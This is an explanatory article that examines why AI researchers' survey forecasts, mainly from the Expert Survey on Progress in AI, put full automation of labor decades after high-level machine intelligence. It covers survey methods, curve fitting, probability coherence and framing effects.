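# Contradictions in AI researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

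## How the surveys ask about AI timelines and when answers contradict each other

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, up to doing everything that people can do. Some forecasters calculate them from explicit models, while others rely on judgement. Forecasts based on judgement often come from large surveys of AI researchers, who know the technology first-hand but are not experts in forecasting.

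AI researchers' answers to surveys about timelines often conflict. In 2023, a large group of researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations seem to consist of tasks. Whether such answers really contradict each other depends on exactly what the survey asked, who answered, and how the organisers combined thousands of answers into one date.

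### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Both dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds in detail. The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part. In 2023 they wrote to every author they could reach from six venues. They had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

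The 2023 survey invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely than others to take part. The answers are mostly quick judgements by people who know the field well. The organisers estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

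No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, chosen at random by software. In 2023 each person dated four tasks out of 39, which gave about 250 answers per task. If the software draws each person's four tasks independently, only about 20 people will have dated any given pair. The organisers put the broadest questions to separate groups, asking some participants when machines would manage all tasks and others when machines would manage all occupations, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Random assignment keeps the survey short and makes the groups comparable, but it also means that, for many pairs of questions, hardly anyone answered both.

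AI Impacts has kept almost all the questions the same from round to round. It described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon", but no report appears to have come out by early December 2026, so 2023 is the latest round with published results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cites the 2047 date among its key findings on timelines.

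Grace and colleagues list earlier surveys going back to 2009, most of which asked AI experts related questions. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That result is an opinion about policy and includes no date, so it cannot contradict a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

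### What the questions ask

A milestone is any AI achievement whose date a survey asks about. The narrowest milestones in ESPAI are single tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech in a noisy room or writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. For these, the survey asks when the task will be "feasible", meaning that a top lab with ample resources would need under a year to get a machine to do it, whether or not any lab would want to.

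The surveys' two broadest milestones are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do it. Both definitions exclude any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A hospital's preference for human surgeons therefore would not delay FAOL if machines could do the surgeons' work better and more cheaply.

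The survey puts every timing question in one of two framings. In the fixed-years framing the respondent receives dates and supplies probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities framing the respondent receives probabilities and supplies dates. Here is how the laundry question works in each, with invented answers:

| | Fixed-years framing | Fixed-probabilities framing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | The same |
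| The survey supplies | 10, 20 and 50 years from now | Chances of 10%, 50% and 90% |
| The respondent supplies | The chance that the task will be feasible within each period | The number of years until each chance applies |
| A possible answer | 30%, 60%, 95% | 5, 15 and 40 years |

The two sample answers could come from the same person. Both describe a probability that rises from 10% at five years to 50% at fifteen and 95% at fifty, and the two framings use different points on that curve. A consistent respondent would therefore give the same forecast in either framing, but in practice the fixed-years framing produces later dates. Half the respondents get each framing throughout the survey, and the published dates combine the two. For HLMI, the longest fixed period is 40 years instead of 50. This began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers have kept it so that the rounds stay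 comparable.

### From thousands of answers to one date

In either framing, an answer consists of three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. The organisers first discard unusable answers, such as incomplete ones. They keep answers of "never", which in 2023 they entered as 100,000,000 years.

Next they fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of smooth curves that statisticians often use for waiting times, and two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve. The cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, giving a probability for every future year. Suppose a respondent answers 9, 21 and 43 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances. A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 8 years fits these points almost exactly, and it gives a 72% chance within 30 years, a figure the respondent never stated. Most answers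 fit less closely because two adjustable numbers generally can't match three points, so the curve only approximates what the person said.

The organisers then average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone arrives within t years, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for n people, the group's probability is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

This averaged curve is the aggregate forecast, and the single date that newspapers quote is the year it reaches 50%. If three respondents give chances of 95%, 55% and 0% that a milestone arrives within 25 years, the mean is 50%, so the aggregate date is 25 years away. That date is the same whether the third respondent expects the milestone in a century or never, which helps explain why the exact number used for "never" made little difference to the analysis.

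The same answers can be analysed in different ways, so a date such as 2047 depends on the statistical analysis as well as on the researchers' opinions. Adamczewski (2024), for example, revised the original analysis of the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

### Two rules of probability

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Two of those rules are enough to test most timeline forecasts.

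The probability that something happens by a given year cannot fall as the year moves later, because anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2045. A person who gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2045 implies a chance of minus 10% that it arrives between those years.

The other rule concerns entailment. One event entails another if the first cannot happen without the second having happened. If A entails B, then for every year t,

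P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t).

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that outperform human workers at every task, including folding laundry. If HLMI arrives by 2050, a machine will be able to fold laundry by then, so a forecaster who gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2050 must give laundry folding at least 40%. The same constraint applies to dates. If a forecaster's 50% date for HLMI is 2047, their 50% date for laundry folding must be 2047 or earlier. It can be much earlier, so a forecast of laundry folding in 2030 and HLMI in 2090 is coherent.

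Averaging preserves both rules. If everyone in a group gives B at least as high a probability as A, the group's mean for B is at least as high as its mean for A. Curve fitting may break the rules slightly, because the organisers fit approximate curves for A and B separately, and two curves that should only touch may cross.

Breaches of the first rule can never appear in an aggregate forecast, because the organisers remove answers with falling probabilities before fitting the curves, and a cumulative gamma curve cannot fall. The only contradictions in the published curves are therefore breaches of the entailment rule.

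### Incoherence, error, disagreement and uncertainty

Some respondents break the simpler rule. In 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 participants because the probabilities went down as the years went up. (An appendix to the same paper puts the number of participants at 196.) Readers can tell that such an answer is wrong as soon as it is given, although they can't tell from the contradiction alone which number is wrong.

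A forecast is wrong if it doesn't match what happens, which takes time to find out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower advances. Their forecasts may still have been coherent. A person can date every task before HLMI, give probabilities that rise smoothly with time, and be thirty years off on all of them. Coherence is a weak test because a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it, but failing it shows that at least one probability does not fit with the rest.

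Experts can also disagree with each other without any of them being inconsistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) by 2040, a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. The two figures cannot be equally accurate, but each may be consistent with everything else the people who gave it believe.

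A forecaster can be very uncertain without contradicting themselves. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 150 is unsure when it will arrive, but their answers are consistent. An aggregate forecast combines this kind of uncertainty with disagreement between respondents, so a flat curve can come from many unsure people or from two confident groups with different views. The confidence bands around the surveys' aggregate curves measure how precisely the average opinion has been estimated. The 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 band because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues point out that this does not mean the respondents' predictions had converged.

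### When two answers count as contradictory

The clearest contradiction is within-respondent incoherence, where one person gives two answers that contradict each other. Few people answer any given pair of questions in ESPAI, so much of the evidence is instead between-respondent incoherence, where different groups give answers that no single coherent person could hold together. This comparison requires similar groups, which random assignment provides, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Answers from different years don't show incoherence in this way, because people learn new things between surveys. For example, the aggregate date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, but ChatGPT launched between the two, which gave researchers a good reason to change their forecasts.

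The two questions must also concern the same event, or two events, one of which entails the other. HLMI strongly entails that any single task is feasible. The definition of "feasible" makes the entailment stronger, because a task counts as feasible up to a year before anyone has built a machine to do it, while HLMI requires machines that can already do everything. The link between HLMI and FAOL is harder to judge. If an occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, then HLMI entails FAOL, and FAOL cannot come later. Grace and colleagues think that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, but they allow that respondents may see a looser connection.

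Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question had no such clause, but it followed questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon. Those earlier questions may well have influenced people's answers, but they did not change what FAOL means, so they cannot make contradictory answers coherent. The disruption clause can, because it makes the HLMI answer a probability conditional on no major disruption. For example, a researcher might see a 20% chance of a disaster that would rule out HLMI before 2050, and a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 if no disaster comes. Her overall probability of HLMI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If HLMI entails FAOL, her probability of FAOL by 2050 must be at least 40%, so she can answer 50% to the HLMI question and 42% to the FAOL question without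 contradicting herself, but an answer of 35% for FAOL would be incoherent.

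## Occupations and tasks forecast later than the human-level AI that includes them

In every published round of ESPAI, AI researchers have forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues report these aggregate dates:

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between the 50% dates |
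|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If occupations are made up of tasks, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) entails full automation of labor (FAOL), so a coherent forecaster would never put FAOL later than HLMI. The definitions slightly strengthen this point, because HLMI requires machines that can already do the work, while FAOL requires only that such machines "could be built". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues described the two questions as "logically similar" in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on the 2016 round.

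### The gap in the raw answers

The published dates come from fitted curves, so the curve fitting might have created the gap. The FAOL date is more likely to be affected because it lies 93 years after the 2023 survey. Half the respondents were given the fixed-years framing, which asked about periods of at most 50 years, so for them the date is an extrapolation.

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data also lists people's original answers, which show the same gap. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years, while the median respondent in the separate group asked about FAOL expected a 50% chance of FAOL in 70. In the fixed-years framing, the average chance within 20 years was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. For the longest periods in the questions, the average was 55% for HLMI within 40 years but only 25% for FAOL within 50.

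Adamczewski then replaced the organisers' gamma curves with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. The gamma curves often miss one of the points, sometimes badly. In one case, a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years had become 99.98%. Most of the gamma fits had been acceptable, however, and the aggregate forecasts hardly moved. He also tried taking the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean. This makes the aggregate curves steeper, but the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL stay close to the published ones, so the gap between them remains.

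The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Adamczewski found that the chances people's fitted curves gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The average of two such clusters rises very slowly, and the published curve for FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. When a curve is that flat, a small change in the size of each cluster can move the 50% date by decades. This may be why the FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023, while the HLMI date moved by 1 year and then 13. The FAOL groups were also smaller, with 97, 202 and 774 people.

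The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears in more than one part of the research community. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected both much sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America, but both groups put FAOL decades after HLMI. Grace and colleagues report even chances of HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104 for the Asian group, and 74 and 169 years for the North American group.

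### Surgeons, AI researchers and unsolved problems in mathematics

Three narrower milestones also come after HLMI in the 2023 aggregates: automating the work of a surgeon, automating the work of an AI researcher, and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. The forecasts for the two occupations raise the same difficulty as the forecast for FAOL. If a surgeon's work consists of tasks, then machines that outperform people at every task also outperform surgeons.

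In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast for automating surgery was 2053, eight years before HLMI. Researchers have since moved their forecasts 14 years earlier for HLMI and later for surgery, so they now expect surgery to be automated after HLMI.

The date for AI researchers is odder because ESPAI respondents also forecast parts of the job. In 2023, they gave an even chance that by about 2035 AI could replicate a published machine-learning study without further human input, and that by about 2042 it could run a new study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The aggregate date for the whole occupation is later than 2047, and later than the date for surgeons. A machine might write conference papers and still be unable to do the rest of an AI researcher's job, such as choosing which questions to study. But HLMI covers the rest of the job too, provided that choosing a research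 question counts as a task.

The mathematical milestone is weaker evidence of a contradiction. ESPAI describes it as solving one of a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The aggregate date is 27 years after the survey, or about 2050, three years later than HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do better than human workers, and nobody knows whether human workers can solve the problems that remain. Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the early 2000s, about a century after Henri Poincaré posed it. Machines slightly better than the best mathematicians might still need decades to solve the next one, so someone can expect HLMI in 2047 and the solution in 2050 without contradiction. The difference is also small enough that chance might account for it,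 since only about 250 people dated the mathematical task.

Whether an AI proof of a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, reaches this milestone depends on how much people helped. Under ESPAI's wording, people can give the AI the list of problems but no further help, so a proof that mathematicians guide does not strictly count. Such a proof might still show that the milestone is close, because a task is feasible under ESPAI's definition once a leading lab could build a system for it within a year. A similar question in LEAP, the repeated survey of experts, had a looser standard. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), LEAP's forecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or "substantially assist" in solving one by 2040. A proof can meet that standard even if people contribute a good deal.

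### Narrow tasks and whole occupations

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Respondents may have understood "task" more narrowly than the survey's designers did. The word may suggest a piece of work with clear instructions and a checkable result, whereas an occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, coping with surprises and taking responsibility over years. ESPAI's examples may encourage the narrow reading, since several of the tasks added in 2023 begin with "a one-sentence description of the task". The dates for AI research fit this explanation well, since researchers expect machines to write a paper on a given question before HLMI and to take over the whole job after it.

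If most respondents think this way, HLMI as they understand it does not entail FAOL, and the two dates do not contradict each other. But 2047 would then be the date for something less than human-level AI, the year when machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every well-defined assignment while still being unable to do some jobs. Quoting it as the date when AI will be able to do everything people do would misreport the respondents' view.

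The questionnaire gives little support to the narrow reading. The HLMI definition covers "every task", with no limit on length or clarity, and the FAOL definition even uses "the task" to mean an occupation. But respondents who finish the whole survey in about 16 minutes may not read the definitions closely.

An older survey suggests that mentioning jobs does not by itself push forecasts into the next century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can match a typical human in most professions. The median respondent gave it an even chance by around 2040 to 2050, close to ESPAI's dates for all tasks. The comparison is rough because the survey polled different experts several years earlier, and "typical human" sets a lower bar than ESPAI does. The most important difference may be that respondents could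 leave out the hardest professions, since the definition required only "most" of them, while FAOL requires them all.

### Physical work and adoption

In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues offer two more suggestions, based on their experience testing the questions. AI Impacts says that test respondents talked aloud about what they thought each question meant as they took the survey. The organisers have not published how many people held each interpretation, so these suggestions are informed guesses.

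One possible explanation is that people think of physical manipulation when they imagine automating an occupation, but not when they imagine automating a task. Slow progress in robotics might then delay FAOL for decades after software could do all desk work. This could help explain the late date for surgeons, but it does not fit the other occupations. Respondents gave an even chance of automating truck drivers by about 2035 and retail salespeople slightly earlier, although both jobs involve moving things. Of the four occupations in the survey, AI researcher has the latest date and involves the least physical work. ESPAI's tasks also include many manual ones, such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and wiring a new house, and the aggregate dates for all the manual tasks come before HLMI.

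The other suggestion is that respondents answered the FAOL question with adoption in mind, estimating when employers will have replaced their workers, even though the survey instructed them to disregard adoption in both questions. "Full automation of labor" does sound more like a description of an economy than of a technology. Even a specialist work, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, states that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

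Adoption could account for the whole gap in 2023 only if respondents expected employers to keep hiring people for some jobs for almost 70 years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. That is somewhat plausible, because full automation in this sense requires that no occupation still employs people, and laws could protect a few professions for a very long time. Misreading the question as one about adoption probably adds some years to the FAOL date. It does not explain the late dates for individual occupations well, though, because a respondent thinking of adoption would also have dated truck drivers by when companies stop employing them, and 2035 is early for that.

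### The questions that come before FAOL

People in the FAOL group first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and dated that as well. Finally, they gave a date for all occupations. People in the HLMI group did not have to look for the hardest task in the same way.

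Searching for the hardest case could easily make a person's forecast later. A person who hears "every task" may picture typical tasks and estimate when machines will manage those. But someone who has just decided that judges, say, won't be automated for 150 years can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge events when they consider the parts separately, deals with effects of this kind.

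Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys are consistent with this idea. Grace and colleagues compared the 50% dates from the fixed-probabilities framing, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The time until FAOL fell by 38 years and the time until the last occupation by 32. The time until HLMI fell by only 12 years and the time until surgeons become automatable by 6, while the time for truck drivers barely changed. The FAOL forecast therefore seems to move with the forecast for the hardest occupation people can think of, as it logically should. If the HLMI group had thought as thoroughly about the hardest task, their date might have been much later.

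The questions about truck drivers and retail salespeople, however, might have made full automation seem closer, because those jobs have early forecast dates. The published data don't show the net effect of the occupation questions, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had gone through the occupations first. Under the narrow reading of "task", the two groups answered about different events and need not disagree, but if the occupation questions caused the gap, both groups answered about the same event and the contradiction is real. In that case, the HLMI group may have been too optimistic because they overlooked hard cases, or the FAOL group may have dwelt on them too much.

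### Researchers' own jobs

AI researchers may also be reluctant to imagine machines replacing them. The FAOL questions name their profession, while the HLMI question is about the abilities of machines in general. Respondents skipped the fixed-probabilities version of the question about when AI researchers would become automatable more often than any other question. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical" (91 answers), followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49).

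None of this is strong evidence of wishful thinking. Even the most skipped question was answered by 90% of those who saw it, compared with an average of 96%. Respondents know their own work best, including which parts are hard to automate. They also expect surgeons to be automated after HLMI, and few machine-learning researchers have a personal stake in surgery. Their forecasts also changed quickly in response to new evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier on the same trimmed measure, far more than the date for surgeons. Reluctance may still have made the dates somewhat later, but people who refused to contemplate their own replacement would not have changed their forecasts so much in just over a year.

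### How much disruption respondents would have to expect

The last explanation would make the answers coherent even if researchers read both questions correctly. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the two questions, and only the HLMI question includes the condition that no major disruption holds science back. If researchers expect such a disruption, such as a war or a pandemic, they should give FAOL a lower probability than HLMI. The published figures can be used to calculate how likely they would have to consider a disruption for this to explain their answers.

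Let N mean that no major disruption happens before year t. One way for FAOL to arrive by year t is for science to continue undisturbed and for HLMI to arrive. If HLMI entails FAOL, the chance of FAOL must be at least as high as the chance of that combination:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(N) × P(HLMI by t, given N).

Dividing both sides by the HLMI forecast gives

P(N) ≤ P(FAOL by t) / P(HLMI by t, given N).

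In the 2023 survey, FAOL reaches 10% in 2037. Adamczewski marks points on the HLMI curve at 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between them gives 31% in 2037, but the curve rises faster at first, so the true figure is probably slightly higher, perhaps 32%. The chance of no disruption is then at most 10/32, or 31%. Respondents would therefore have to see at least a 69% chance of a major disruption to science by 2037, only 14 years after the survey. If the HLMI figure were 30% or 35% instead, this minimum would be 67% or 71%.

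The same calculation works without any curve, using the average answers in the fixed-years framing for 10 and 20 years ahead:

| By | Chance of FAOL | Chance of HLMI without disruption | Chance of no disruption, at most | Chance of disruption, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 (average answers) | 6.0% | 18.3% | 33% | 67% |
| 2037 (published curves) | 10% | about 32% | 31% | 69% |
| 2043 (average answers) | 12.3% | 34.7% | 35% | 65% |

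These figures are minimums because they assume that a disruption would rule out HLMI by the date in question. If HLMI could still arrive despite a disruption, respondents would have to think disruption even more likely. If respondents disagree with one another, the minimum applies to an average of their views that gives more weight to those who think HLMI is likely to come soon.

AI researchers probably don't see a two-thirds chance of disruption within a decade or so. In answer to another ESPAI question, they gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 14% that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within the next 100 years. Less extreme disasters would also count as disruptions, and a government ban on AI research might, but these would have to make up most of the two-thirds. If respondents put the chance of a disruption at a more ordinary 10%,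 allowing for it would lower their HLMI forecast for 2037 from 32% to 29%, closing only 3 of the 22 percentage points between HLMI and FAOL. The FAOL question also did not mention disruption, and many respondents probably never considered it.

### A single date for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski argues for treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and merging the answers. He gave the two groups equal weight and took the median probability for each year. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

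His main reason is that readers rarely see both results. Among the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for either milestone; six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He thinks publishing two dates side by side lets people choose the one they prefer. He also points out that the organisers already average the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, which also produce different dates, so anyone who objects to merging HLMI and FAOL should object to that too.

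Merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is not quite comparable to merging the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings. Those two framings clearly concern the same event, so a coherent person would give the same forecast in both, but HLMI and FAOL may not be the same event to respondents. If respondents take "task" in a narrow sense, the merged curve averages forecasts of two different events, and 2073 is not a forecast of either. If they mean the same event, averaging is a reasonable compromise, but it gives no reason to think that the truth lies in the middle. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. He recommends quoting two points on the curve, 2048 and 2103, instead of a single year, which shows how uncertain the forecast is. But a reader who sees only the combined figures cannot tell that people who considered tasks and people who considered occupations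 gave dates about 70 years apart.

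## Experiments that change the wording of the same question

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates may be an effect of wording, but respondents may also have taken the two definitions to mean different things. A cleaner experiment keeps the definition the same and changes only the form of the answer. ESPAI does this for every timing question, using software to assign half the respondents to the fixed-years framing and half to the fixed-probabilities framing.

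### Supplying years or supplying probabilities

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents who supplied years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, while those who supplied probabilities gave it an even chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups.

Both groups should have produced nearly the same curve, because random assignment means that their opinions were similar on average, and the two framings only elicit different points on that curve. Each group had more than 800 members, so chance could separate the two averages by only a few percentage points. The actual difference 17 years ahead is about 20 points. The average probability is 50% in the fixed-probabilities group and about 30% in the fixed-years group, if one draws a straight line between the fixed-years group's average answers for 10 and 20 years.

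The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues saw a framing effect in all their 2016 prediction questions and in their pilot studies. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the 2022 effect as "very robust".

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also found a framing effect, in a survey outside the ESPAI series. In late 2019, the researchers asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave timelines 57% shorter than those in the fixed-years framing, slightly more than the 50% difference in 2023. The estimate adjusts for respondents' backgrounds, and framing was the only significant predictor in the analysis. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert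 Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 survey's new definition of human-level AI makes much of its data hard to compare with ESPAI's. The comparison between framings is unaffected because everyone newly contacted in 2019 got the same definition.

The two framings gave HLMI dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That move is still informative because the organisers used the same mix of framings both times. Even the later of the two 2023 dates, 2057, is earlier than the combined 2022 date of 2060. ESPAI therefore seems better for showing whether researchers' expectations have changed than for establishing which year they expect.

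### What the fitted curves contribute

The 34-year figure depends little on curve fitting. The fixed-years group gave HLMI an average chance of 35% within 20 years and 55% within 40. Without any extrapolation, a straight line between those averages reaches 50% after 35 years, almost the same as the fitted result.

The result for the fixed-probabilities group depends more on the fitted curves. Someone who answers 9, 21 and 43 years has only implied that the chance within 17 years is between 10% and 50%. A gamma curve through those points puts it at 36%, but other smooth curves would give somewhat different figures. If the gamma curves were too high at that point for most people, they would make the group's date too early. Any such error is probably modest, since the median respondent in this group gave 20 years for the 50% chance. Adamczewski's flexible curves, which pass through every point,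 also left the aggregate forecasts almost unchanged. Curve fitting might explain a few of the 17 years between the framings, but probably not most of them.

The 57% figure from 2019 depends more on extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues used the year in which each respondent's fitted curve reached 50%. Suppose a respondent gives chances of 5%, 10% and 20% within 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve close to those answers doesn't reach 50% for well over a century, a date the respondent never considered. Only the fixed-years framing produces many such cases, because the other framing asks for the 50% date directly. Some of the 57% may therefore come from the shape of the gamma curve.

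The longest period in the fixed-years framing might also influence answers. Because of an old mistake by the organisers, this period is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for every other milestone. Respondents might treat the last period as "the distant future" and give it much the same probability whatever its length, which would make HLMI look nearer than the other milestones. But this can't explain much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because respondents gave FAOL less than half the probability of HLMI even with ten extra years. Every published round has used 40 years for HLMI, so the data don't show how much the last period matters.

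### Which framing to believe

In reporting the 2016 results, Grace and colleagues noted that earlier forecasting research had found the same kind of difference but did not make clear which framing was more accurate, so they averaged the two. Averaging is reasonable when nothing favours either framing, but there is no reason to expect the average to be more accurate than both.

One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities framing asks when a milestone will become 90% likely, which implies that it will at some point. A sceptic has to write "never" or make up an enormous number of years. In the fixed-years framing, the same person can enter 5% for all three years. If many sceptics write a moderately distant year instead, the fixed-probabilities dates will be too early. The opposite error is also plausible, since people who haven't thought about the matter may give low percentages out of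 caution, which would make the fixed-years dates too late. ESPAI can't separate these explanations because each respondent answers in only one framing.

A better experiment would give both forms of the question to the same people. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys. Each person answered the same two sets of six forecasting questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats reversed the second time. A similar study of AI researchers, using milestones expected within a year or two, could show which framing gives more accurate dates.

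ESPAI also estimates the date indirectly. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years at the same speed. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years, close to the answer from the fixed-probabilities group. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because human-level performance in one area is much less than HLMI. However, Grace and colleagues point out that most respondents had seen progress speed up, which would make 19 years too long.

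### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a 2023 study on the risk of human extinction. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. A follow-up survey of the same sample gave examples of probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become US president, and then asked for the answer as odds, "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

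The comparison doesn't carry over directly to AI timelines, because the respondents were members of the public rather than AI researchers, and they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by a set year rather than the date of an achievement. The follow-up also changed two things at once, so the effect might come from the odds, the examples, or both. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest percentages people normally use. After reading about lightning, the same person might express the same vague feeling as one in many millions.

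Forecasts of dates leave less room for this kind of effect because most of the probabilities involved are far from zero. The size of an effect also depends on the measure used. The extinction estimates differ by only 2 percentage points, while estimates under the two framings of HLMI differ by about 20. Ratios matter more to people deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster, and percentage points to people asking whether HLMI is likely by 2040.

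AI researchers may also be less susceptible than the public. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training could protect them, and they report that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If lack of practice with small probabilities inflated the answers, one would expect those researchers to give lower probabilities. But people who already worry about AI may simply think about it more.

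### Stable answers about extinction

Wording made much less difference in ESPAI's own experiment on extinction. In 2023, random groups of respondents each received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about future AI advances causing it, another was about human inability to control future AI systems causing it, and the third was the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years. The medians were all 5% or 10%. All respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%.

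| Outcome in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| HLMI is extremely bad in the long run | 2,704 | 38% |

These answers look fairly coherent. Extinction within 100 years entails extinction at some time, and the version with the time limit did get lower answers. The version about losing control is a slight exception, since more people gave it at least 10% even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. With groups of these sizes, a difference of 4 percentage points could easily be chance, but it can still visibly change the median. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more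 rises from just under half to just over half.

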